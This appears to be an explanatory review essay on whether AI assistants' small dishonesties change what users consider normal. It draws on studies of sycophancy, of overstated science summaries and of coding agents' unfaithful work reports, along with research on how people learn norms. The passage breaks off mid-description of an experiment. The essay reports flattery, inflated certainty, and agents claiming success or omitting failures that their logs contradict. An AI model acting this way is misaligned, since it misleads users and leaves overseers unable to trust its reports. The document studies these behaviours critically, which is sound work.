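# Whether AI Assistants' Small Dishonesties Change What Users Consider Normal

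## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions, comment on drafts and carry out computer tasks when a user asks in ordinary language. People now use them for a lot of small office work that once meant asking a colleague.

Suppose a fundraiser at a charity uses an AI assistant for a day. She pastes in a rambling draft appeal that never names a sum, and the assistant calls it compelling and nearly ready to send. She then asks for a summary of a study which concludes that school breakfasts may help attendance, and the assistant writes that they do. Later she asks it to merge two donor lists and remove the duplicates. It merges the lists but fails to remove the duplicates, and reports only "Merge complete". None of this does much harm, and a person could have done the same things.

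The question is whether people who encounter small dishonesties from AI assistants every day come to see such conduct as common, then as acceptable, and then practise it on one another. Norm drift is a gradual change of this kind across a population. No study has yet tested the whole sequence. The evidence on parts of it comes from several fields that use "norm", "lie" and "normal" in different ways, so the terms need care.

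### What counts as small routine dishonesty

Small routine dishonesty is a minor, everyday statement or omission that leaves a more favourable impression than the speaker's own evidence supports. An observer applying this definition needs to know what evidence the speaker had and what a listener would conclude. For the breakfast summary, the observer needs the study and the sentence about it, and for the donor lists, the task log showing the failed step and the message on the screen.

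The draft is harder to check because no log records how good it is. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) offers a workaround. It tested four versions of one assistant, partly by submitting the same piece of work and describing it in different ways, as something the user wrote, did not write, liked or disliked. If the verdict improves when the user claims authorship, nothing in the text supports the extra praise.

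Nothing here depends on what a machine believes or intends, although the usual definition of lying does. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, applies this to AI: a model lies when its statement conflicts with its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement. Researchers then have to establish what the model believes, which they sometimes can't do. In those cases, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined". The traditional definition would also miss "Merge complete", whatever the assistant believed, because the message is true but incomplete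 and the definition doesn't cover silence or misleading truths.

The "negligent falsehood", which *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed as a standard for AI systems, is closer to small routine dishonesty. It is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, made when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judgement depends on the information the system had, on what AI of the day can understand, and on the standards of the subject. It doesn't depend on the system's reasons or beliefs. Evans and colleagues left out beliefs partly because a rule that only forbids a system to contradict its beliefs gives it an incentive to believe convenient falsehoods. Small routine dishonesty is broader than their standard because it includes omissions and slanted truths. It is also harder to judge, since people will disagree more about what impression a sentence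 leaves than about whether it is false.

Norm drift concerns what the user sees and then does, so it doesn't depend on whether "dishonesty" is the right word for a machine that may intend nothing. If the fundraiser picks up the habit and tells a donor that breakfasts help when she has read only that they may help, she is being dishonest in the ordinary sense.

The term also overlaps with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user more than the facts warrant. Calling the weak draft compelling is sycophantic, but hiding a failed step is not. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that researchers measure sycophancy in very different ways. Some count agreement with factual mistakes, while others count support for the user's side in a quarrel or for the user's politics. A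 finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

The definition excludes honest errors, where the evidence supported the statement, as when an assistant copies a wrong figure from an official table. Invented references are harder to classify. *The MASK Benchmark* distinguishes such hallucinations from lies, since a lie involves knowingly stating a falsehood. Most invented references still count as small routine dishonesty under the definition used here, because the assistant had no record of the article but cited it without a caveat, making its answer look better supported than it was. If the assistant searched a database and got back a false entry, it made an honest error. Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what the assistant drew on, and a careful study would count those cases separately.

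With politeness, the test is whether anyone relies on the words. Ramsauer (2026), in *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, reprints two questions from Kant that fall on opposite sides of this test. Kant asks whether "your obedient servant" at the end of a letter can be a lie, and remarks that it deceives no one. He also asks whether a reader may say what an author expects when the author asks "How do you like my work?" and will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Kant gives no answer there, and Ramsauer reads the case as one of temptation, in which a falsehood would spare everyone an uncomfortable moment. An assistant's "Great question!" is close to the closing formula of a letter, but "Nearly ready to send" is not, because the fundraiser may rely on it and send the draft. If users come to hear every compliment from an assistant as a formula, compliments that were once dishonest will become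 merely polite over time, because they will no longer deceive them.

Deserved praise is not dishonest, however warm it is. But many subjects offer nothing to check praise against. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives relationship problems, moral dilemmas and emotional crises as examples. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister and the assistant replies that she behaved well, it may be right. Naveed and Fain used pairs of accounts that told the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often the assistant cleared both narrators of blame. A single verdict doesn't show whether the praise was deserved, and occasionally both parties are blameless. But an assistant that regularly clears whoever is telling the story is responding more to the teller than to the facts.

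### Four things that can shift

Social psychologists distinguish two kinds of norm, following *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). A descriptive norm is a person's belief about how common a behaviour is. An injunctive norm is her belief about how much others approve or disapprove of it. She also has her own standard of what is acceptable, which guides her behaviour and which she uses to judge other people's. Her actual conduct is distinct from these beliefs and from her standard. For the rounded-up summary, a researcher would ask the fundraiser how many of her colleagues would write "helps", how many would object to it, and whether she would object herself, and would then look at what she wrote.

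The answers need not move together. Cialdini and colleagues watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital garage and find a handbill on the windscreen. When the floor was already covered in litter, 41% dropped the handbill; when it was clean, 11% did. The general rule against littering was the same on both floors, so conduct changed with visible evidence of what others do while the injunctive norm presumably stayed put. (The researchers took that rule from earlier work and did not measure it in the garage.)

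People can also change their beliefs about what others think without changing their own views. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, questioned 1,063 people in five waves around the June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. Afterwards people perceived more public support for it, but their own opinions did not reliably change. In a separate experiment that presented such a ruling as likely, both perceived support and personal opinions changed. Clark and colleagues found that the 2022 *Dobbs* ruling, which ended the federal right to abortion in the United States, had no direct effect on personal opinions. People came to perceive more public support for abortion, although the ruling might have suggested the opposite to them. The researchers attributed this to heavy news coverage of opposition to the decision.

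Other gaps are common in workplaces. Someone can learn that nearly all their coworkers round up and still be sure that they would all condemn it if asked. A manager who disapproves of padded reports may pad one on a bad day.

The everyday word "normal" blurs the difference between the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe (2016), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about twenty quantities, such as hours of television a day. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal. For lies told in a week, the mean answers were 24.25 for the average, 2.75 for the ideal and 8.43 for the normal amount. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal figure fell between the average and the ideal, and both helped to predict it.

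A further experiment showed that people build this mixture as they learn. Participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", each with a grade for how well it worked for hunting. When they set a slider to the length of a normal stagnar, both the average length they had seen and the length that earned the best grades influenced their answers.

This matters for norm drift because if people come to believe that small dishonesty is more frequent, their sense of what is normal should rise even if their ideal has not changed. For lying, the "normal" number people gave is close to the geometric mean of the average and the ideal, which is about 8.2 lies a week. This is not a general rule, but if it were, doubling the perceived average would raise the normal number to about 11.5. For money cheated on taxes, people put the normal amount ($637) slightly above the average ($605),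 and some of the exceptions reappeared when Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample.

It is less certain whether people who come to see a behavior as normal also come to see it as right. Bear and Knobe think they may, but call the evidence limited, and most of what they cite concerns young children. A rise in the share of people who call exaggeration normal could mean that people think it is more common, less bad, or both, so a survey needs to ask about each separately to tell which.

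### The claim as a chain of five links

The claim consists of five links, each of which needs its own kind of evidence and could fail even if the others hold.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user meets small routine dishonesty from an assistant | Tests and usage records that compare an assistant's statements with the evidence it had | The conduct is rare in the tasks people actually bring |
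| The user takes it in as conduct | Studies of what users notice | The user believes the praise and never finds the failed step |
| The user counts it as evidence of what people do | Experiments that compare learning from an assistant with learning from a person | The user concludes only that chatbots behave this way |
| The user relaxes her own standard | Repeated measurements of the same people over weeks | She thinks the conduct common and still thinks it wrong |
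| The user acts differently towards people, and others learn from her | Experiments on behaviour after AI use; field studies of how dishonesty spreads | Colleagues object, or she keeps her habits with people separate |

Every link in the chain has to hold for the same person. If each link held for half of the people who reached it, the whole chain would hold for about 3% of users. The real fractions are unknown, and with very many users, even 3% is a lot of people.

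The weakest point may be whether users notice sycophancy at all. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), citing work by Noshin and colleagues, reports that they are unlikely to. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings of respect, trust or satisfaction between an assistant's default behaviour, which was already sycophantic, and two versions instructed to be agreeable. This result is equally consistent with users not noticing the sycophancy and with users noticing it but not minding. Users who don't recognise flattery can't learn from it that flattery is common. Their standards could still change without any belief about dishonesty, if they get so used to flattering feedback that a colleague's frank comment starts to seem rude.

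Much of the evidence on the later links comes from random assignment, in which chance decides who gets which assistant, so the groups differ on average in nothing else. Researchers often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). They usually call a d of about 0.2 small. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who believed they were dealing with an AI later judged a stranger's work more harshly than people who believed the same program was a human, with a d of 0.24. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group was harsher than about 59% of the other group.

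A result like that is evidence about the last link in the chain, but it doesn't test the middle. Gu and colleagues propose "norm leakage", in which habits that users practise on assistants, such as curt commands, carry over into their dealings with people. Someone could become harsher in this way without forming new beliefs about what people do or relaxing their standards. A spillover (an effect of behaviour in one setting on behaviour in another) is therefore weak support for norm drift unless the researchers also measured beliefs. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how long such effects last and how large they are in the real world.

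### Norms about assistants and norms about people

The claim that AI assistants' small dishonesties change what users consider normal requires users to come to believe that everyone flatters, not just that chatbots do. A user can become convinced that chatbots flatter, and discount all their compliments, without changing her view of her colleagues. A survey that found growing numbers of people calling AI insincere would therefore be no evidence of a change in what users consider normal among people.

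People also hold assistants to standards. In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, which Naveed and Fain cite, truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they expect of AI. But in Naveed and Fain's own experiments, people who got the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions. So even apart from the standards users hold each other to, what they say they want from assistants can differ from what they reward in use.

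There are reasons to expect the two sets of norms to stay separate. Gu and colleagues note that spillover is more likely between settings that seem alike, and that the remaining differences between talking to an AI and talking to a person may weaken it. Evans and colleagues argue for holding AI to stricter standards of truthfulness than people, partly because high standards may be easier to meet and check in machines. People who accepted this view would apply different norms to AI and to each other. Evans and colleagues also suggest that spillover could raise standards, if public debate about truthful AI makes people care more about truthfulness from any source. On the other hand, assistants write like colleagues and about the same subjects, and a newcomer to an office may have little else to go on when working out how people there give feedback.

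How far the two accounts mix depends on source weight, which is how much one observation of an assistant counts, compared with one observation of a person, when someone judges what people commonly do. If the weight is zero, the chain stops at its third link, however often assistants flatter. If the weight is one tenth, twenty inflated compliments a day from an assistant affect a user's judgment of what people commonly do as much as two a day from colleagues would.

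## How often assistants flatter, overstate and hide errors

Users can pick up a habit from assistants only if assistants show it often. Researchers have measured flattery, overstated findings and unreported failures, mostly in separate studies. Some studies count replies, others count sentences or whole reports, so a higher rate for one behaviour doesn't mean users encounter it more often.

### Flattery

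Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison between assistants and people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 language models three sets of texts in which someone describes a past or planned action, and counted how often the replies approved of the action.

The first set held 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human answer from a newspaper-style columnist or a top-voted Reddit comment. Among the replies that took a clear side, people approved of the action 39% of the time, and the models between 77% and 94% of the time. The paper's main finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", with 48% for the advice questions alone. Both figures are differences in percentage points. The models averaged about 87% on advice, more than twice the human rate, while a relative increase of 49%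 would have put them at only 58%.

The result depends heavily on including only replies that "took a clear side". Most replies neither openly approved nor openly disapproved, and the researchers left those out of the main measure. The study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), contains the counts needed to calculate shares of all replies.

| Who replied | Openly approved | Openly disapproved | Neither | Approved, among replies that took a side |
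|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 58% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

The most consistent difference between people and models is in disapproval. People openly disapproved in 19% of their replies, and none of the 11 models did so in more than about 7%. Approval varied much more, and Mistral 7B, a small model, approved no more often than people did. So someone who takes her troubles to an assistant instead of to Reddit will hear much less criticism, but may or may not hear more praise. The table also shows that GPT-5 openly approved about twice as often as the older GPT-4o, which the main measure doesn't show. These shares of all replies are less reliable than the published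 rates, because two human annotators agreed on 84% of replies when choosing between approval and disapproval, but on only 49% when they also had to separate implicit approval from neutrality.

The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases when they could answer only with a verdict, and in 56% when they could reply freely. After one poster found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. The human rate of siding with the poster is 0% for this set only because the researchers selected posts that readers had judged this way, and individual readers may still have taken the poster's side.

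The third set had 6,560 statements about actions that could do harm, such as pretending to have sent documents earlier or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a side. The rate ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. There is no human comparison for these statements.

The 39% baseline for advice is probably too low for studying norm drift. It comes from strangers on Reddit and professional columnists, who have no friendship to protect, and a user's friends and colleagues are likely to be gentler with her. The gap between an assistant and the people she talks to could therefore be much smaller than 48 points.

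Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, on a version of GPT-4o that came before the update OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. Newer models do better on at least one measure. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* tested 17 models by asking whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user then preferred the opposite answer but gave no argument for it. Depending on the model, answers reversed in 5% to 56% of cases. The eight closed models, all from OpenAI or Google, reversed in at most 17.5% of cases, and more capable models reversed less often. Reversals were most common on education (39%) and on relationships and the workplace (32% each), and least common on the environment (7%).

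That test leaves out praise, because its instructions told the models not to open by addressing the user or her preference. Naveed and Fain measured praise in GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, by comparing its feedback on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics with and without a remark from the user. When the user said she had written the piece, the feedback was more positive in 80% of the pairs that differed. If the remark had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. It was 95% when she said she really liked the piece and 2% when she said she really disliked it. Instructing the assistant to put accuracy before agreement lowered the figure for authorship from 80% to 64%. The default assistant also cleared both narrators of blame in 25% of 1,591 pairs of accounts of the same conflict.

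The two results are compatible. An assistant may keep its opinion about a four-day week when the user disagrees, but still rate a draft more highly once it is told who wrote it. The second habit matters more for the fundraiser with the weak appeal, and there is much less evidence that it is declining.

### Overstated findings

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original studies. They looked for three kinds of overstatement: dropping quantities to generalise about a whole category, turning a past-tense result into a present-tense fact, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that a procedure to redirect blood flow in the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical options, but DeepSeek's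 summary called it a safe and effective treatment option.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this sort. The number was 45 to 60 higher in ChatGPT-4o's summaries, depending on the wording of the request. The increase was 56 to 73 for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 26 to 67 for DeepSeek. Claude models did best, with changes between −1 and 20, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Most models made more of these claims when asked to be accurate. ChatGPT-4o's increase went from 45 to 60 when it was told not to introduce inaccuracies.

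Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts, using 100 full-length medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, while the experts' were not. The odds of a summary being broader than its article were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates it a little because odds are not probabilities. If 30 in 100 expert summaries made a broad claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 in 100 model summaries did.

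Some of these cases aren't small routine dishonesty. The count includes changes from "was associated" to "is associated", which few readers would criticize a colleague for. Peters and Chin-Yee also checked only whether the broader claim appeared in the original, not whether the evidence supported it.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models changed the certainty of a claim, for example from "may help" to "helps", when rephrasing single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain. When the models simply paraphrased a scientific finding, between 37.5% and 64% of the outputs differed in certainty from the original. Rewriting the finding as news raised this to about 75% for two of the models. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to add certainty as to remove it, which would mean that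 roughly a fifth to two fifths of the plain paraphrases sounded more certain than the original. The errors can also accumulate. With one Claude 4.5 model, 20% of radiology sentences had gained certainty after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Certainty is hard to judge, and the 129 people who checked a sample agreed only weakly with each other. The judging model's ratings matched the group's average better than a typical member's did, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than the rating of any one sentence.

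Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which people inflated around 30% of scientific findings when passing them on through press releases, news and social media. The methods differ, but on this rough comparison assistants are about as bad as people writing in those media. They look far worse than experts writing for doctors. Which comparison matters for norm drift depends on whose summaries the assistant replaces. If the fundraiser used to get her science from headlines, she may see no more overstatement than before.

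The most recent models still overstate what papers establish. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference, hid those papers from the search tool, and asked six frontier systems whether anyone had studied the questions. The systems claimed 43 times that an existing paper nearly answered the question. An independent check found 34 of those claims wrong because the paper differed in several essential parts. When Zyskind asked the same models to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. The separate checks used the full text when available, so the original answers may have rested on less evidence.

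A second result in the same study avoids this problem because it compares answers based on the same papers. When forced to answer yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and mostly described related work as having largely answered the question. Across 22 models, the more capable ones were more accurate when forced to choose but had a larger gap between their forced and ordinary answers, with a correlation of 0.81 between capability and the gap.

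Zyskind's results don't fit well with the idea that overstatement, like flattery, comes from a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models made a researcher's idea sound less original than their own judgment implied, even though a researcher hoping for a new idea wants to hear that nobody has tried it.

### Unreported failures

Coding agents are assistants that edit files and run commands for a programmer, often for a long time without supervision, and then report what they did. Because the software keeps a log, researchers can compare the report with what the agent actually did.

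Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it established. The annotators did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test. But a report usually makes many claims, and a single unfaithful one was enough for it to be counted, so the share of unfaithful claims must be a good deal lower.

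The researchers also collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, a developer reported that tables were missing from a database, and the agent changed the code and said the change "ensures tables exist". The same errors came back when the developer restarted the server. The agent's new routine had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, and only its claim about the result was unsupported.

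*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, gives some evidence that agents' reporting errors tend to overstate success. Nine of the builders' final reports made claims that the logs did not support, and all nine claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and none of them conflicted with the logs. Carelessness alone would have made some reports too gloomy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four regressions (tasks on which performance had got worse) that it had recorded itself. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users can believe an agent that admits failure and should check one that reports success.

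It isn't clear whether this is improving. Yang and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues, who found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems developers raised with their agents. That could mean agents make more false reports, or that they now make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

Neither study includes reports written by human programmers, so neither shows whether a colleague would have claimed less. The evidence also comes from software, where logs are good. No one knows how often assistants misreport office tasks such as merging a donor list, and an office worker is less likely than a programmer to run something that would expose the failure.

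### What developers say they want

Developers' published rules forbid much of this conduct. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids even white lies, as well as false impressions deliberately created with true statements. The second rule would cover "Merge complete" if anyone could show that the impression was deliberate. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or change their position just to agree.

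The test of reversed opinions comes close to measuring compliance with that last rule, and the five GPT models tested reversed themselves in about 12% of cases. It is harder to tell from most of the other rates how often models broke a rule. Cheng and colleagues, for example, measured how often models approved of a user's behaviour, but approval is a white lie only if the model had grounds to disapprove, and they did not establish whether it did.

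Anthropic's rule on white lies is stricter than ordinary manners. An assistant that followed it would be more candid about a friend's poem than most people are, and its users would see few small dishonesties to learn from. The measured rates describe systems that fall short of their makers' stated aims, so they could drop quickly if training improves. A multi-year study of norm drift therefore can't assume that assistants will behave the same way throughout.

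According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), OpenAI also suggests that users try custom instructions, and Anthropic suggests using neutral language, checking other sources and talking to someone they trust. This advice mainly helps people who already suspect they are being flattered.

### Whether users notice

Some users notice when an assistant flatters them. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from July to December 2025, to study how people recognise sycophancy. Some users had learned the stock phrases. Others tested for it by submitting business ideas they knew to be bad, putting the same question to a rival assistant, or pretending to be somebody else. One said that he now skips the compliments and goes straight to the content. He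 treats praise from an assistant as a formality and is no longer deceived by it.

The study shows how people detect flattery but not how many do, because the researchers searched for posts about flattery and related habits and so mostly found people who had already spotted it. For the same reason, the study is weak support for the earlier claim that users are unlikely to notice.

A small experiment supports that claim better. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students debugged two machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them, but both were designed to behave alike when the student had made no mistake. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% said they had detected no difference, and on average the students rated the two equally helpful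 and reliable. However, these students were novices, who would struggle to know when a chatbot should have disagreed. The experiment also varied only agreement, and gushing praise may be easier to spot because a reader needs no expertise to find "Beautiful question" excessive.

People can mistake sycophancy for fairness. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed a real conflict with a model instructed either to justify their actions or to condemn them. In written reflections afterwards, 7% of the first group and 8% of the second called the model objective or unbiased, which was not a significant difference.

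Naveed and Fain's participants did seem to notice when the flattery was reduced. On a five-point scale, people who discussed policy questions with the version instructed to put accuracy first rated it 3.66 for respect, while those who used the most sycophantic version rated it 4.47. For trust, the accuracy-first version got 3.73 and the default 4.26. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so the lower ratings may be a response to coldness more than to candour.

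The three behaviours probably differ in how easy they are to notice. Users can see a compliment, but they can't always tell that it is undeserved. They can catch an overstated summary only by reading the original, which they asked for a summary to avoid. A false report of finished work stays hidden until something breaks, but is then hard to miss. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed up, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages before the matter was settled, and 40% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other conversations. In these cases, the agent had also explicitly admitted the problem. If people learn directly from using assistants every day that false reports are common, programmers will probably learn it first.

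### What users can learn without noticing

If an assistant flatters a user by calling her draft compelling and she believes it, she thinks the judgment was honest. Dishonesty she doesn't notice can't teach her that people lie, so the second step in the causal chain fails.

Someone who reads several summaries a day, most of them in the confident present tense, gets used to how they sound. "May be associated with" can then start to look timid or badly written, even if she doesn't believe that anyone is exaggerating. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret broad unquantified claims, suggests that models may normalise such claims in science summaries in cases where people would be cautious. This is a prediction about language, and the study doesn't follow anyone's writing over time.

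Whether the result counts as dishonesty depends on what the writer knows. If the fundraiser has read only the assistant's summary and tells her donors that breakfasts help, she is passing on an error in good faith. If she has read the study and still writes "helps" because that is how people write such sentences, she has given donors a better impression than her evidence supports. In the second case her conduct has changed even though her beliefs about honesty haven't. A survey on how common or acceptable she thinks exaggeration is would miss this change. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare her sentences with her sources.

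Praise can shift in a similar way. Bear and Knobe's participants learned about an invented hunting tool and based their idea of a normal one partly on the average of those they had seen. If people do the same with feedback, a user whose drafts are nearly always called "compelling" or "excellent" will come to see those words as ordinary feedback. A colleague who says "this is fine, but the second paragraph drags" will then sound colder than he means to. He may notice the user's reaction and say "excellent" next time, although he doesn't think so. The assistant's flattery will then have led him to tell a small lie, without either of them recognising it as flattery.

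Participants rated Naveed and Fain's accurate assistant low on respect, as we would expect if they were used to inflated praise. But each participant saw only one version of the assistant, so they must have formed their standard of respect before the study. It may have come from months of using other assistants, or from the ordinary expectation that people soften their criticism.

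## How people learn what is normal from one another

People learn how much exaggeration is acceptable mostly by watching their colleagues, and seldom by asking them. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on this kind of learning. In nearly all of them, participants learned from other people, and most sessions lasted under an hour. The experiments bear on the middle steps by which an AI assistant's dishonesty might influence users: whether someone who thinks a behaviour is common comes to think it acceptable, and whether she then copies it.

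Cialdini and colleagues found that drivers in a hospital garage littered more when the floor was already littered. Some drivers also saw a researchers' helper, posing as another visitor, drop a handbill. This made them more likely to drop their own on a littered floor but, if anything, less likely to on a clean one. Cialdini and colleagues had predicted this, because seeing someone drop paper draws attention to the floor, and a clean floor shows that hardly anyone litters there. If honesty works the same way, an assistant's gushing praise could make a user in a frank office more aware of how frank her colleagues are. It would be more likely to encourage flattery in an office where people already flatter each other.

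### From common to acceptable

People tend to judge behaviour more leniently when it is common, a mental shortcut psychologists call the "common is moral" heuristic. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, tested it in nine experiments. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to invest for the benefit of the whole group. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), participants judged after every round whether the choices were right or wrong and whether the players should lose money for them. They thought better of generous choices than of selfish ones, but judged both more leniently when most players made them. Whether they would spend their own money to punish selfishness also depended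 on how common it was.

The result on punishment matters because objections from colleagues are one thing that could stop norm drift. If people object less to a behaviour as it spreads, this protection weakens when it is most needed. Lindstrom and colleagues also simulated populations whose members all used the shortcut, and found that the shortcut alone produced norms that stay stable and then change suddenly. Real norms may change for other reasons. But if norms about honesty behave like the simulated ones, a few years without visible drift would be poor evidence that norms won't change later.

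People seem to judge common behaviour less harshly even when it has a victim. The preprint *Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* describes three experiments with 905 people, who judged the same unequal outcome less harshly when a common action had caused it than when a rare one had. They also wanted less punishment when the action was common.

One reason may be that people don't keep the two kinds of norm separate. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) used an implicit association test, which estimates how closely people link two ideas from how quickly they sort words for them together, and found a strong link between "common" and "moral". In further experiments, participants inferred what people ought to do from what people do, and vice versa. They also confused the two when recalling what they had read. What people commonly do affected participants' moral judgments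 "even in another land", so the examples don't have to come from neighbours or colleagues.

Surveys show the same link. In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021) used answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent than others did tended to think it more justified. Each person also tended to rate the behaviours they thought more frequent as more justified. The data come from a single wave of the European Values Study, in 1999, so they can't show which belief came first. Someone who cheats on their taxes and sees nothing wrong with it may assume that everybody does it. And if people mostly avoid serious wrongs, milder behaviours will be both more common and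 easier to justify.

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, addressed the question of order by telling people how common a behaviour was and measuring what changed. In five studies, 2,270 people read short scenarios about everyday behaviour, including cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch and talking in a library. They rated each behaviour on 100-point scales, then answered trivia questions as a distraction. They then reread the scenarios, which now said that either 80% or 20% of the people present were doing it, and rated each behaviour again. The table shows the changes for the undesirable behaviours as effect sizes pooled over the five studies.

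| What people rated | After reading that 80% did it | After reading that 20% did it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behaviour was common greatly changed people's beliefs about others but barely changed their own moral views and intentions. Some of the large effect on approval may come from people carrying the 80% figure over from one question to the next, although Deutchman and colleagues ran a further analysis to rule this out.

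People's own moral views shifted differently for different kinds of behaviour, which the average doesn't show. People judged unfair acts, such as cheating on a test, slightly less harshly after reading that the acts were common. They judged harmful acts, such as stealing lunch, slightly more harshly whichever figure they read. Rounding up a research finding is probably closer to cheating on a test than to stealing lunch, so the slight softening is probably the more relevant result.

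Lindstrom and colleagues found a clearer change in people's own judgments than Deutchman and colleagues did. Lindstrom's participants saw many rounds of an unfamiliar game and judged the choices made in it, while Deutchman's read one sentence about things they had held opinions on since school. Most adults also have firm opinions about lying, but many have never thought about whether an assistant or a colleague should change a study's "may help" to "helps". Their views on that could be easier to change.

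A false belief about other people's standards can cause harm even if nobody's own standard changes. Suppose everyone in an office privately dislikes inflated progress reports but thinks the others accept them. Nobody will complain, and each person will take the silence as confirmation.

### Copying violations and copying compliance

Changes in conduct are harder to study than changes in belief, because the researcher has to give people something real to gain by breaking a norm. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, did this with 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each student chose a charity. In every round, the student and the charity each started with 100 units, worth $10, and the student could give some units to the charity, take some from it, or leave both amounts alone. Other people rated taking as the least appropriate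 choice, but between 42% and 45% of the students took money in the first round, when they had no information about others.

The students then played 19 more rounds in groups of two or four. What one student did never affected another's money, so nobody had a reason to retaliate or to set a good example. The groups differed only in what the students could see:

- In the first condition, they saw nothing of each other's choices.
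- In the second, they saw what each member of the group had given or taken in every earlier round.
- In the third, they also saw whether each member had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. The researchers meant this to create a slight sense of having something in common, which they call social proximity.

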